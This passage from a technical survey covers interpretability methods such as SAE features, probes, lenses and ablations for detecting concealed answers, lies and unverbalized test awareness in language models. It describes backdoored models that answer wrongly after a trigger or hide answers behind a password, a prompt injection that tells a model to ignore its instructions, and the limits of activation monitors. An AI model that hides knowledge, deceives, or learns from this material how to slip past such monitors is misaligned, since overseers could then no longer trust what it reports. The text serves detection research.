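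Such a measure is hard to validate because nobody knows which responses involve the concept. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes this problem for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Asking the model whether it noticed a test changes its input, and knowing that a prompt came from a benchmark doesn't show that the model recognised it as a test. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to write the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations.

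They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The J-lens's best median across four benchmarks was 0.717, and the best linear probe reached 0.661. Part of the shortfall could come from the symbol itself. With a system prompt that reminded the model of its training, the symbol marked 99.7% of questions from an exam-style benchmark but only 5% of harmful requests from a safety benchmark. The symbol seems to track whether a prompt looks like an exam better than it tracks suspicion about a user's motives.

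### Divergence between a middle layer and the output

A lens turns a middle layer's vector into a probability distribution over tokens, and the distance between this distribution and the model's output needs no chosen concept. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For an output distribution p and a lens distribution q,

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

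where H is entropy. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common.

In the example of the sum, the output gives "48" a probability of 82% and "24" a probability of 18%, ignoring other tokens. Suppose the lens shows the reverse at a middle layer. The average of the two distributions is then 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.68 bits, so the divergence is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits. A harmless difference can score much higher. If the lens gives the English word "big" a probability of 100% and the output does the same for the Chinese word for "big", the divergence is 1 bit, because it compares only the probabilities of tokens and treats words with the same meaning as different.

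Chen and colleagues count a token as settled at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. The sum would meet that threshold by the middle layer, even though the preferred answer later changes from 24 to 48. The threshold suits their purpose of measuring how much work a model does on each token, but it would not detect this mismatch.

Their results also suggest that difficulty can cause divergence. In one answer from GPT-OSS-120B, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while the numbers after "+" and "=" settled late. Across eight model variants and four mathematics and science benchmarks, responses in which more tokens settled in the last 15% or so of the layers tended to be more accurate. The average correlation was 0.69, though it was −0.66 in one of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Chen and colleagues calculated the correlations from the averages of five groups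 of responses, which makes a relationship look stronger than it is for single responses. Still, these results give no reason to treat late changes as a sign of dishonesty. They also rely on the plain logit lens, which can misread a middle layer and make a stable prediction appear to change late.

### The path of predictions as an anomaly detector

Belrose and colleagues used predictions from every layer instead of just one. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine multiple-choice tasks, applied the tuned lens at each layer, and recorded the log-probability of each possible answer. With four answers and 36 layers, this produces a path of 144 numbers. They fitted two standard outlier detectors only to paths from normal prompts, without any examples of the attack to be detected.

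The attack was a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. It told the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For comparison, Belrose and colleagues used a baseline that ignores predictions and measures how far a middle-layer vector lies from the usual ones. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked prompts from normal ones, using the better of the two outlier detectors:

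| Task | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Prediction paths | Single-layer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.75 |

On the other three tasks, both methods scored 1.00. The paths contain information about the attack, but the baseline did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks. A harmless instruction of the same form would be a useful further control, because any unusual prompt might produce an unusual path.

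Hard questions also tend to take more layers before the model's top answer stops changing. Belrose and colleagues measured difficulty by how late in training the model's answer to a question stabilised, and found correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 with this layer count on eleven tasks. A detector fitted to easy questions might therefore flag hard ones.

### Fixing the concept, layer and position in advance

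A researcher who searches every feature, layer and token will almost certainly find something that looks like a mismatch. With 16,384 features at each of 26 layers, a 100-token response has about 43 million activations. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of looking like a mismatch by accident, about 43 would.

Choosing the concept, its features and the layer before seeing the results avoids this. *U-Space*, for example, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth. If a study picks the best of several options, it should do the same for its baseline. The paper on evaluation awareness also tested activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation vector. The best of 18 ways to read the oracle had a median AUROC of 0.632. The same model without the oracle training scored 0.362 when read in that way, but 0.580 with the best of the 18 ways for it.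 A fair estimate of the gain from training is the difference between the two best scores, which is about 0.05 rather than 0.27.

Accuracy also depends on the token position. Dingeto identified Gemma-2-9B's hidden answer 85% of the time from the last token of each option, 79% from the average over the option's tokens, and 53% from the first token. Free-form responses have no such obvious position, so Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, add the same question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", to the end of every response. They fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply and subtract one probe score from the other. The subtraction cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

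### Pooling over tokens and spans

Concealment is usually a property of a whole response, so the token scores have to be combined into one. Averaging them dilutes a brief signal, while taking the maximum picks up any stray activation. If each token has a 0.1% chance of a false activation, about 63% of 1,000-token responses will contain at least one. Longer responses therefore tend to have higher maximum scores, so a fair test compares responses of similar length.

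Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured this trade-off with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks placed in long prompts. One probe that used maximums missed none of them but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The version they selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest window. It missed 3% and flagged 1.2%. The same problem arises with any score that varies from token to token, including the activation of an SAE feature.

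Another approach is to average the activation vectors first and run an SAE on the result. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on the average vector of each turn in a conversation. Its normalised reconstruction error on these averages was 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an SAE trained only on single tokens. With a token-level SAE, it is therefore better to encode each token first and pool the feature activations afterwards.

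Maximums of token-level features seem better for finding a single revealing phrase, while turn-averaged features seem better for finding something that runs through a whole answer. Der and colleagues gave a judge model lists of active features and asked it to pick the matching text from ten. It succeeded 95% of the time with the maximums and 74% with the turn-averaged features. But when the judge compared how completely two lists described a text, it rated the turn-averaged list higher 88% of the time.

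Der and colleagues give an example similar to the problem of the sum. A model had written that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, although the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", whereas the active token-level features were only for digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues picked this example by hand, and the feature might respond to a kind of puzzle that models often get wrong, whether or not the answer is right. Running the SAE on the same sentence with 88 in place of 95 would help to settle this.

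Shorter spans can also make a measure less dependent on particular words. A token-level feature for reconsidering a plan may fire on "Please wait by the entrance" and miss "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". Wang and colleagues tested this by removing cue words from passages in which someone changes a plan. A feature from one of their chunk-level SAEs, which use averaged passages, still detected 66% of the passages, compared with under 5% for features from token-level SAEs. However, a chunk-level feature can't show which token it responded to, and averaging may hide a one-word lie.

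### Calibrating on other data

Thresholds and learned directions need to come from data that isn't in the final test. Dingeto fits the direction on honest answers from the base model, the version not yet trained to hide answers, and then applies it to the altered model. Dingeto also retracted an earlier finding that a fixed direction could still work on a model trained to evade it. That finding came from fitting and testing on the same questions. With separate questions, the reading fell to the level for questions the model couldn't answer.

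Calibrating on honest answers also prevents a probe from scoring well just by detecting the model's choice and reversing it. This is possible when a question has two options and the model gives the false one, because the true answer is always the option it didn't choose. A probe that Dingeto trained and tested on such cases scored 0.985, but when Dingeto trained the probe on honest answers and tested it on false ones, its score dropped to chance.

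### Comparing with the text and with raw activations

The features add nothing if someone who reads only the text can detect the mismatch equally well. In one benchmark in the study of evaluation awareness, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the § symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Any method with access to the prompt could score well on this benchmark without detecting awareness of a test.

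Dingeto tested how well several detectors could distinguish between questions whose answers a Gemma model withheld, having been trained to give wrong answers, and questions it couldn't answer. A detector that used only the text had an AUROC of 0.517, one that used the model's outward behaviour had 0.645, and one that used its activations had 0.718. The activations evidently contained information that the other two detectors missed, but the activation detector's advantage was only 0.073 over the behavioural detector, compared with 0.201 over the text detector.

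Hollinsworth and colleagues built a test in which the text alone can't show whether a statement is a lie. They used eight versions of one Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it, so the same denial can be a lie from one version and true from another. Their probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, while asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing the log-probabilities of an admission and a denial gave 0.913. Output probabilities are therefore worth including as a baseline even when the text alone can't identify lies.

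The other baseline is the probe recommended earlier, which uses the raw residual stream. If it clearly does better than the SAE features, the SAE may have lost the information, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong features. If the two do equally well, the features may be preferable because a person can inspect what activates them.

### How many flags are right

Most flags are false alarms when concealment is rare, as in the earlier example with one lie in 1,000 replies. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 responses conceal something, and that a detector flags 80% of these and 5% of the rest:

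| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealing | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not concealing | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | 538 | 9,462 | 10,000 |

Of the 538 flags, 40 are correct, or about 7%. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4%. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common concealment is. Kramár and colleagues allowed for the rarity of attacks when they set their thresholds, by weighting errors on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

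The flags are still useful for deciding what to read. The 538 flagged responses include 40 of the 50 concealing ones, so concealment is about 15 times more common among them than in a random sample. A second detector with the same error rates would narrow the list to about 57 responses, 32 of them concealing, if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. But two detectors that read the same activations will often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

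## Testing whether a feature affects the output

A mismatch score can show that a model represents something it doesn't write, but a feature can be active without any later layer using it. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers change it, run the remaining layers, and compare the new output with the original.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, change one feature at a time with a formula that covers all the usual edits:

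h′ = h + (τ − f) d

Here h is the residual stream vector, f is the feature's activation, d is its decoder direction, and τ is the activation the researcher wants the feature to have. Ablation sets τ to zero or to the feature's average activation, steering usually raises it, and patching sets it to the activation the feature had on another prompt. The same kind of edit works with a J-lens direction in place of d.

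Ablation tests whether the output on a given text depends on the feature. Steering tests whether the feature can change the output. It often sets the feature to strengths it never reaches in ordinary text, so successful steering doesn't show that the feature influenced the original answer.

Patching isolates one difference between two prompts. In an example from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a model reads "The teacher" and must choose between "is" and "are". The researcher gives one feature the activation it had on "The teachers" and records the change in log P(are) − log P(is). Everything else stays the same, so the change measures how much that feature contributes to the choice of verb.

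Patching thousands of features one by one is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each feature's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. If the slope is 0.2 and the activation rises from 1 to 6, the estimated effect is 1.0. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Marks and colleagues found the estimates accurate except in some early parts of the network, where they were too low. Averaging the slope over ten points between the two activations improved the estimates.

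A common mistake is to replace the residual stream with the decoded output of the edited features, which also deletes the reconstruction error. In the earlier example with x = (3, 4, 1), ablating the one active feature leaves only the error, (0, 0, 1), and raises the logit difference from 2.4 to 6.9. If the edit also deletes the error, the difference falls to 0, so the ablation appears to lower the difference instead of raising it. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's errors severely disrupted Pythia-70M. The formula above avoids the problem because it changes only one feature's contribution.

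### Controls

Removing almost anything from the residual stream changes the output a little, so the effect of an ablation should be compared with that of a control. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), researchers ablated nine features linked to a task that a model had picked up from examples in its prompt, and kept the reconstruction error. Accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead ablated 20 random sets of nine features that were about as strong and as common, accuracy averaged 93.6%, so the drop came from the task-linked features, not from the size of the edit. Cho and colleagues used similar controls, five for each single-token feature.

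The output also has to remain usable after an edit. If a model answers "True" before the edit and writes nonsense after it, that doesn't show that the edit changed how the model classifies the statement.

### Features that a probe uses and features that the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe for truth relies on the same features as the model it reads. They gave Gemma-2-9B's chat model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and analyzed the residual stream at layer 20. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features twice, first by how closely each feature's decoder direction matched the probe's direction, and then by how much a small change in the feature would alter the difference between the logits of "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, although chance would give fewer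 than one.

Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements. Ablating 16 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating 16 random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. The probe's reading changed most when the features that ranked high only for the probe were ablated.

The contrast partly results from the design, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features for their influence on the answer. It was smaller in a stricter test, in which they ranked the features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half. In that test, ablating the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe's features.

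A probe's top features have little effect partly because some are hardly active on the prompts, which leaves little to ablate. When the researchers also considered activation when selecting features for the probe, the flip rate rose from 6.1% to 17.6%.

On 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not improve. The features seem to push the model towards the word "True" whether or not the statement is true. Someone who counted the changed answers without checking their direction could easily have reported that the ablation had removed a deception mechanism.

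### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separate features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly change the output. For each feature, they take the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.

For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They take the best-ranked token from the list and calculate

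P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without the amplification. If amplifying the feature raises a token's probability from near zero to 40% and makes it the top-ranked token, the score is about 0.4.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 that responds to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

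Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores, and features in the last third showed the reverse. Features in between had low scores on both. These middle features may still matter, because both scores depend on the logit lens, which misses features that mainly affect attention.

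Selecting features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge model scores each response from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 (86%) at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 (21%) at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with the lower scores that AxBench's creators had published for SAEs, rather than with their own unfiltered results. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

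Their edit also replaces the residual stream with the decoded features, so it drops the reconstruction error. Some of the change in the output could come from dropping that error.

In a study of honesty, an early feature that responds to talk of deception may detect the topic well but have almost no effect on what the model says. A researcher who wants to know why the model gave a false answer would do better to start with features that have a measured effect on that answer.

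### Does a readable feature steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared whole SAEs to test whether features with clearer meanings are more useful for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE on interpretability, using detection tests of its feature labels, and on steering, using AxBench.

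The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. In a random pair of the SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among SAEs with about 50 active features and slightly negative, though not significantly, among those with about 520. When the researchers compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the average correlation was 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. Sparsity may therefore explain part of the overall correlation.

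Wang and colleagues also propose a way to select features for steering. They amplify one feature and measure the change in token confidence. In their preferred version, token confidence is −log p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.6, this value falls from 1.20 to 0.51, a change of −0.69. They prefer features that cause large changes in either direction.

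| Model | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, which overstates the difference. Compared with no selection, the new criterion improved results by an average of 127.6% and the output score by 75.1%, and the reported figure is the difference between these percentages. The direct improvement over the output score is about 30%. Even that may be too high, because the researchers tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

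After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. But the interpretability score was still calculated for each SAE as a whole, so the result doesn't show that the selected features were hard to interpret.

The confidence criterion is less suitable for explaining a particular answer, because it ignores which token becomes more likely. A feature that pushes the probability of "the" close to 1 could score as high as one that does the same for "48". To explain why the model wrote "48" and not "24", a researcher should measure how much the feature changes the difference between those two logits.

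### Predicting errors and correcting them

Nourbakhsh and colleagues' study shows that a feature's ability to predict the output can differ greatly from its effect on the output. They gave the 1-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. SAE activations at the end of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715.

Many of the predictive features reflected the format of the test. For example, a feature might fire more strongly whenever the right answer is A. To find such features, the researchers reordered the options and varied the prompt's wording. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this and the other filters. After further selection, the researchers intervened on 55 features, setting each one's activation to zero, setting it to its average, and raising it by three different amounts.

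When Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited the chosen features in the question or the answer options, the gap between the logits of the right answer and the strongest wrong one changed by 0.187 on average. Editing random active features changed it by 0.146. Edits to the chosen features corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but in about 41,000 edits, the chosen features turned only 35 wrong answers into right ones and turned 36 right answers into wrong ones. At the last token of the prompt, editing the chosen features had a smaller effect than editing random ones.

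The researchers also adapted HalluSAE, an existing method that selects features for detecting hallucinations. Its features changed the logit gap by 1.76 at the last token, over ten times as much as the chosen features, but they didn't correct significantly more answers. They were active on more than half of the prompts, and 95.5% of them failed the format checks.

A feature can predict errors because it tracks how difficult or ambiguous a question is. Removing that feature wouldn't give the model the knowledge it lacks. The researchers used small models and edited one feature at a time, so editing larger groups of features might have more effect.

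### Later layers that offset an ablation

An ablation can also make an important feature look unimportant. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they removed one attention layer's output, another layer often made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads across a wide range of text, though the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

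Removing a feature can change the output by less than the feature's direct contribution, as if later components had responded to the removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that some later components always oppose the signal. Suppose a feature adds 3 to a logit difference and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the feature adds. Together they contribute 1.5. Removing the feature also removes the neuron's −1.5, so the logit difference falls by only 1.5, half of the feature's direct contribution, even though no component has switched on to compensate.

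To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied those neurons' activations in steps. They call each setting a dose, λ. It is +1 at the normal activation, −1 at the activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 halfway between. If a later component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. The contributions mostly followed a straight line:

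contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at λ = 0, and γ is how strongly it depends on the signal. A negative γ means the component opposes the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between.

The study covers neurons and similar components, not SAE features, and the researchers chose components whose output tokens related to truth or falsehood. The share of opposing components could be quite different elsewhere.

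On the dose scale, setting a feature to zero can be a more extreme edit than it sounds. If a feature's activation is 5 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, the statements differ by only 1, but setting the feature to zero is a dose of −9, far outside the range where Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines. Patching in the value 4 is a dose of −1, which tests the difference between the statements much more directly.

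### Following an effect into the next layer

To see whether later layers restore or use an ablated feature, a researcher has to know which later features depend on it. A quick method is to look for a feature in the next layer with a similar decoder direction, but *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) shows that this misses many connections.

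Researchers looked for sets of three features in Pythia-160M: one in the residual stream after layer 7, one in the output of layer 8's MLP, and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They ablated the MLP feature wherever it and the layer 7 feature were both active. They counted an effect as strong if the ablation changed the last feature's activation by at least two standard deviations.

Of 262,735 candidate sets, 38,125 showed a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, neither the earlier feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the last feature, so selecting sets by that cutoff would have missed them. A cutoff of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1%. High similarity was nevertheless useful for finding strong effects, which appeared in 70.2% of the sets where the MLP feature and the last feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

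In Gemma-3-4B, a cosine cutoff of 0.7 missed 53.6% of the strong effects, but Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model. The cutoff is also strict for finding effects, because one feature can strongly affect another by adding a moderate amount in its direction. It suits a search for two copies of the same feature. Pairs of features with similar directions are therefore good candidates to test, but a low cosine is no evidence that two features are unconnected.

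### Do written reasoning and direct answers share features?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model's answer depends on the same features when it writes out its reasoning first as when it answers directly. They recorded the features active at the answer position in each case, using only questions on which the two answers agreed. They then subtracted the features active in both cases from the residual stream of the direct answer and measured how far the answer's probability fell (Δp).

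The table gives average drops on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. The controls are features that were active only in the direct answer.

| Model | Shared features | Same number of controls | Controls with the same total size | Same number of the strongest features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.642 | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.678 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.356 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.378 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.145 | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.156 |

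The shared features clearly affect the output more than the controls do. But removing the strongest features did slightly more damage than removing the shared ones, so the shared features may matter mostly because they are strong.

Overlap barely predicted the effect. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp 54% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Researchers who reported only the overlap could have called the reasoning faithful on many questions where the shared features had little effect.

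A high Δp, which Wang and colleagues treat as evidence of faithful reasoning, has other possible explanations. Both sets of features come from the position where the model is about to answer, so they could represent the chosen answer or the format of the question instead of the reasoning. The researchers found that leaving features for the bare letters A to D out of the ablated set made almost no difference, but a feature for "the answer is B" might not fire on the letter alone.

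Format is harder to rule out as an explanation. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, ablating Gemma-2-9B's shared features lowered the answer's probability by 0.88. Ablating only those that were shared on over 90% of the questions lowered it by 0.83. Features that appear on nearly every question can hardly represent the reasoning for a particular one. Such features had much smaller effects in the two Qwen models. A more direct test would be to change a step in the written reasoning and check whether the shared features and the answer also change.

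### Naming the kind of evidence

A claim about a feature should state whether it rests on activation, prediction or intervention. Here is how this applies to the earlier example, in which a model writes "48" as the sum of 15 and 9 after the user mentions a friend's answer:

| Evidence | Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Features for 24 are active when the model writes "48" | The model represents 24 at that point | Whether 24 has any effect on the answer |
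| Prediction | Features for the friend's answer predict mistakes on new questions | Their activations carry information about mistakes | Whether they cause the mistakes |
| Intervention | Ablating those features makes "24" more likely than "48", and matched controls don't | The answer depends on them in these prompts | Whether the model would otherwise have been honest, and why it followed the friend |

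The +3.6 contribution from features for the sum, calculated earlier, belongs in the first row because nothing in the model had been changed.

Finding no effect from an intervention is weaker evidence than finding one, because other features may carry the same information, for example after feature splitting. Before concluding that the model doesn't use a concept, a researcher can ablate all of these features together and use a probe to check that the information is gone.

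## Results on lies, concealed answers and errors

To test a lie detector, researchers can make a model give wrong answers to questions they know it can answer correctly. The best-controlled results of this kind come from raw activations. In direct comparisons, SAE features have at best matched raw activations on average, but they have helped explain how models handle unfamiliar names and text.

### Reading a concealed answer from raw activations

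Dingeto's lie-detector study, from September 2026, uses the raw residual stream without an SAE. Dingeto made the main model, the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, conceal answers either by prompting it to answer against what it knew or by fine-tuning it to answer correctly when the prompt contained a trigger and wrongly when it didn't. Dingeto also tested two Gemma models that other researchers had altered. One gave correct answers only after a password, and the other had gone through circuit-breaking, a training method meant to disrupt the processing behind unwanted answers.

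Dingeto counted a question as known only if the original model answered it correctly in every rotated order of its options. A model guessing among four options would pass about once in 256 questions. When the altered model got a known question wrong, Dingeto counted the answer as concealed.

The detector scores each option along a "recognition" direction, which Dingeto fitted on the original model's honest answers. Anyone using the detector therefore needs a copy of the model from before the alteration.

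In the model with the trigger, the option that scored highest based on the activations was the concealed answer 82% of the time, compared with 30% when the scores were based only on the text of the options. On questions the model couldn't answer, the figure from the activations was 21%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

Detecting that a model is concealing something is harder than finding the answer it conceals, because a model that doesn't know the answer also gets the question wrong. Dingeto used the AUC (area under the curve, the same measure as the AUROC defined earlier) to measure how well the detector separates the two cases. Suppose two concealed answers score 1.1 and 0.6 and two unknown ones score 0.8 and 0.2. The concealed answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank the cases in the wrong order.

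| Altered model | Activations | Text only | Model's outputs | Activations and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | not reported |
| Password | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-breaking | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The rows use different questions and settings, so only comparisons within a row are fair. The AUC of 0.718 is modest partly because some option always scores highest, even when the model has not learned the answer.

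For the circuit-broken model, the outputs alone did as well as the activations. This model and the password-locked one gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which can be seen in the outputs. In a separate test with prompted lies, Dingeto grouped the wrong answers by the model's confidence and compared them with honest answers. As confidence rose, the AUC from outputs fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the AUC from activations stayed near 0.95. Activations seem most useful when a model lies confidently, although this test covered only one model.

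The concealed answer was readable only in the middle of the network. Accuracy under prompted deception peaked at layer 24 and, near the output, fell back towards the level for unknown questions. Someone who checked only the last few layers would probably have missed the answer. Concealed answers could also be read in eight models from five families, with accuracies between 0.70 and 0.87, but some kinds of training can make activation monitors less reliable.

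### Does the model know what a probe can decode?

A probe may decode something by using clues in the text, so its success doesn't by itself show that the model knows it. When Dingeto tested a model trained to conceal answers on open-ended trivia questions, the right answer could be picked out from the candidates 74% of the time using activations and 68% using the text alone. The right answer is often the candidate most relevant to the question.

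A probe can also learn to compute an answer that the model never computes. Questions the model can't answer are a good check, because a probe that computed the answers itself should succeed on them too. Dingeto's probe scored near chance on such questions.

The strongest evidence that the model knew the answers is still that it gave them in every option order when it had no reason to hide them. The activations show that the information was also present while the model was writing something else. Dingeto also showed that the model can use this information. When he added the recognition direction at the tokens of a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. An ablation did not show that the model needs the direction.

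Failure to decode an answer is harder to interpret. After Dingeto applied an unlearning method, meant to remove knowledge from a model, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never known. This drop is consistent with the knowledge being gone. But as Dingeto acknowledges, a little further training can restore some of what such methods remove, so the weights may still hold part of it in a form the probe can't read.

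A model isn't necessarily lying when its internal features represent the correct answer but it writes a different one. It might be playing a role or following an instruction to answer wrongly. In these experiments the researchers know why the answers differ because they created the reason, but a detector used on an ordinary conversation would show only that they differ.

### Near-perfect scores and prompt length

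Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports almost perfect lie detection, also from raw activations without an SAE. The method stacks the vectors of all the tokens at one layer into a matrix and computes its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the vectors extend along each of the matrix's main directions. The score is the share left over after the first eight, averaged over layers:

residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all singular values)

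Nyoma trained GPT-2 small to answer questions wrongly after a trigger word and correctly otherwise. The residual rank averaged 0.165 for the lies and 0.076 for the honest answers. A second model, trained only on the wrong answers, scored 0.077. Nyoma concluded that the higher score reflects a conflict between the model's knowledge and its output. When three chat models lied in a roleplay, the lie scored higher than the honest answer on all 92 facts tested.

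Residual rank also depends on prompt length. A matrix with n rows has at most n non-zero singular values. If these are all equal, the residual rank is 1 − 8/n, which is 0.20 for 10 tokens and 0.38 for 13. Real singular values are far from equal, but longer prompts will still tend to have a higher residual rank whatever the model is doing. The trigger lengthened GPT-2's short prompts, while the model that had learned only wrong answers was never given a trigger. Length could therefore explain part of the difference that Nyoma attributes to conflict.

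Nyoma's main check for the effect of prompt length used one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 20 facts. Padding the honest prompts with repeated copies of "Note:" until they were as long as the lying prompts raised their average from 0.160 to 0.179. The lying prompts averaged 0.238, and the two groups still separated perfectly. However, repeated tokens tend to have similar vectors, so they lengthen the matrix without adding many new directions. Varied text of the same length would be a stricter control.

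A bluffing game gives better evidence that length is not the whole explanation. Two models either invented a lie to win or told a teammate the truth. The prompts were nearly equal in length, and the lie scored higher than the truth on all 35 facts. But the instructions differed, so the score could reflect the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. Ruling that out would require using the same prompt throughout and comparing responses in which the model lies with those in which it doesn't.

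Nyoma also trained linear probes on the lies of one model family and tested them on others, with an average AUC of 0.933. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts, the AUC of probes trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost zero, though transfer between Qwen and a third model held up. Nyoma leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved because padding affects that model unusually strongly.

Adding the lie direction to honest answers did not produce lies. The correct word disappeared for all eight facts, but the model wrote things like "Harmony" in place of "Mercury", and no answer met Nyoma's stricter criterion of a specific, plausible falsehood. Subtracting the direction from lies never restored the correct answer.

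### SAE features and raw activations on the same lies

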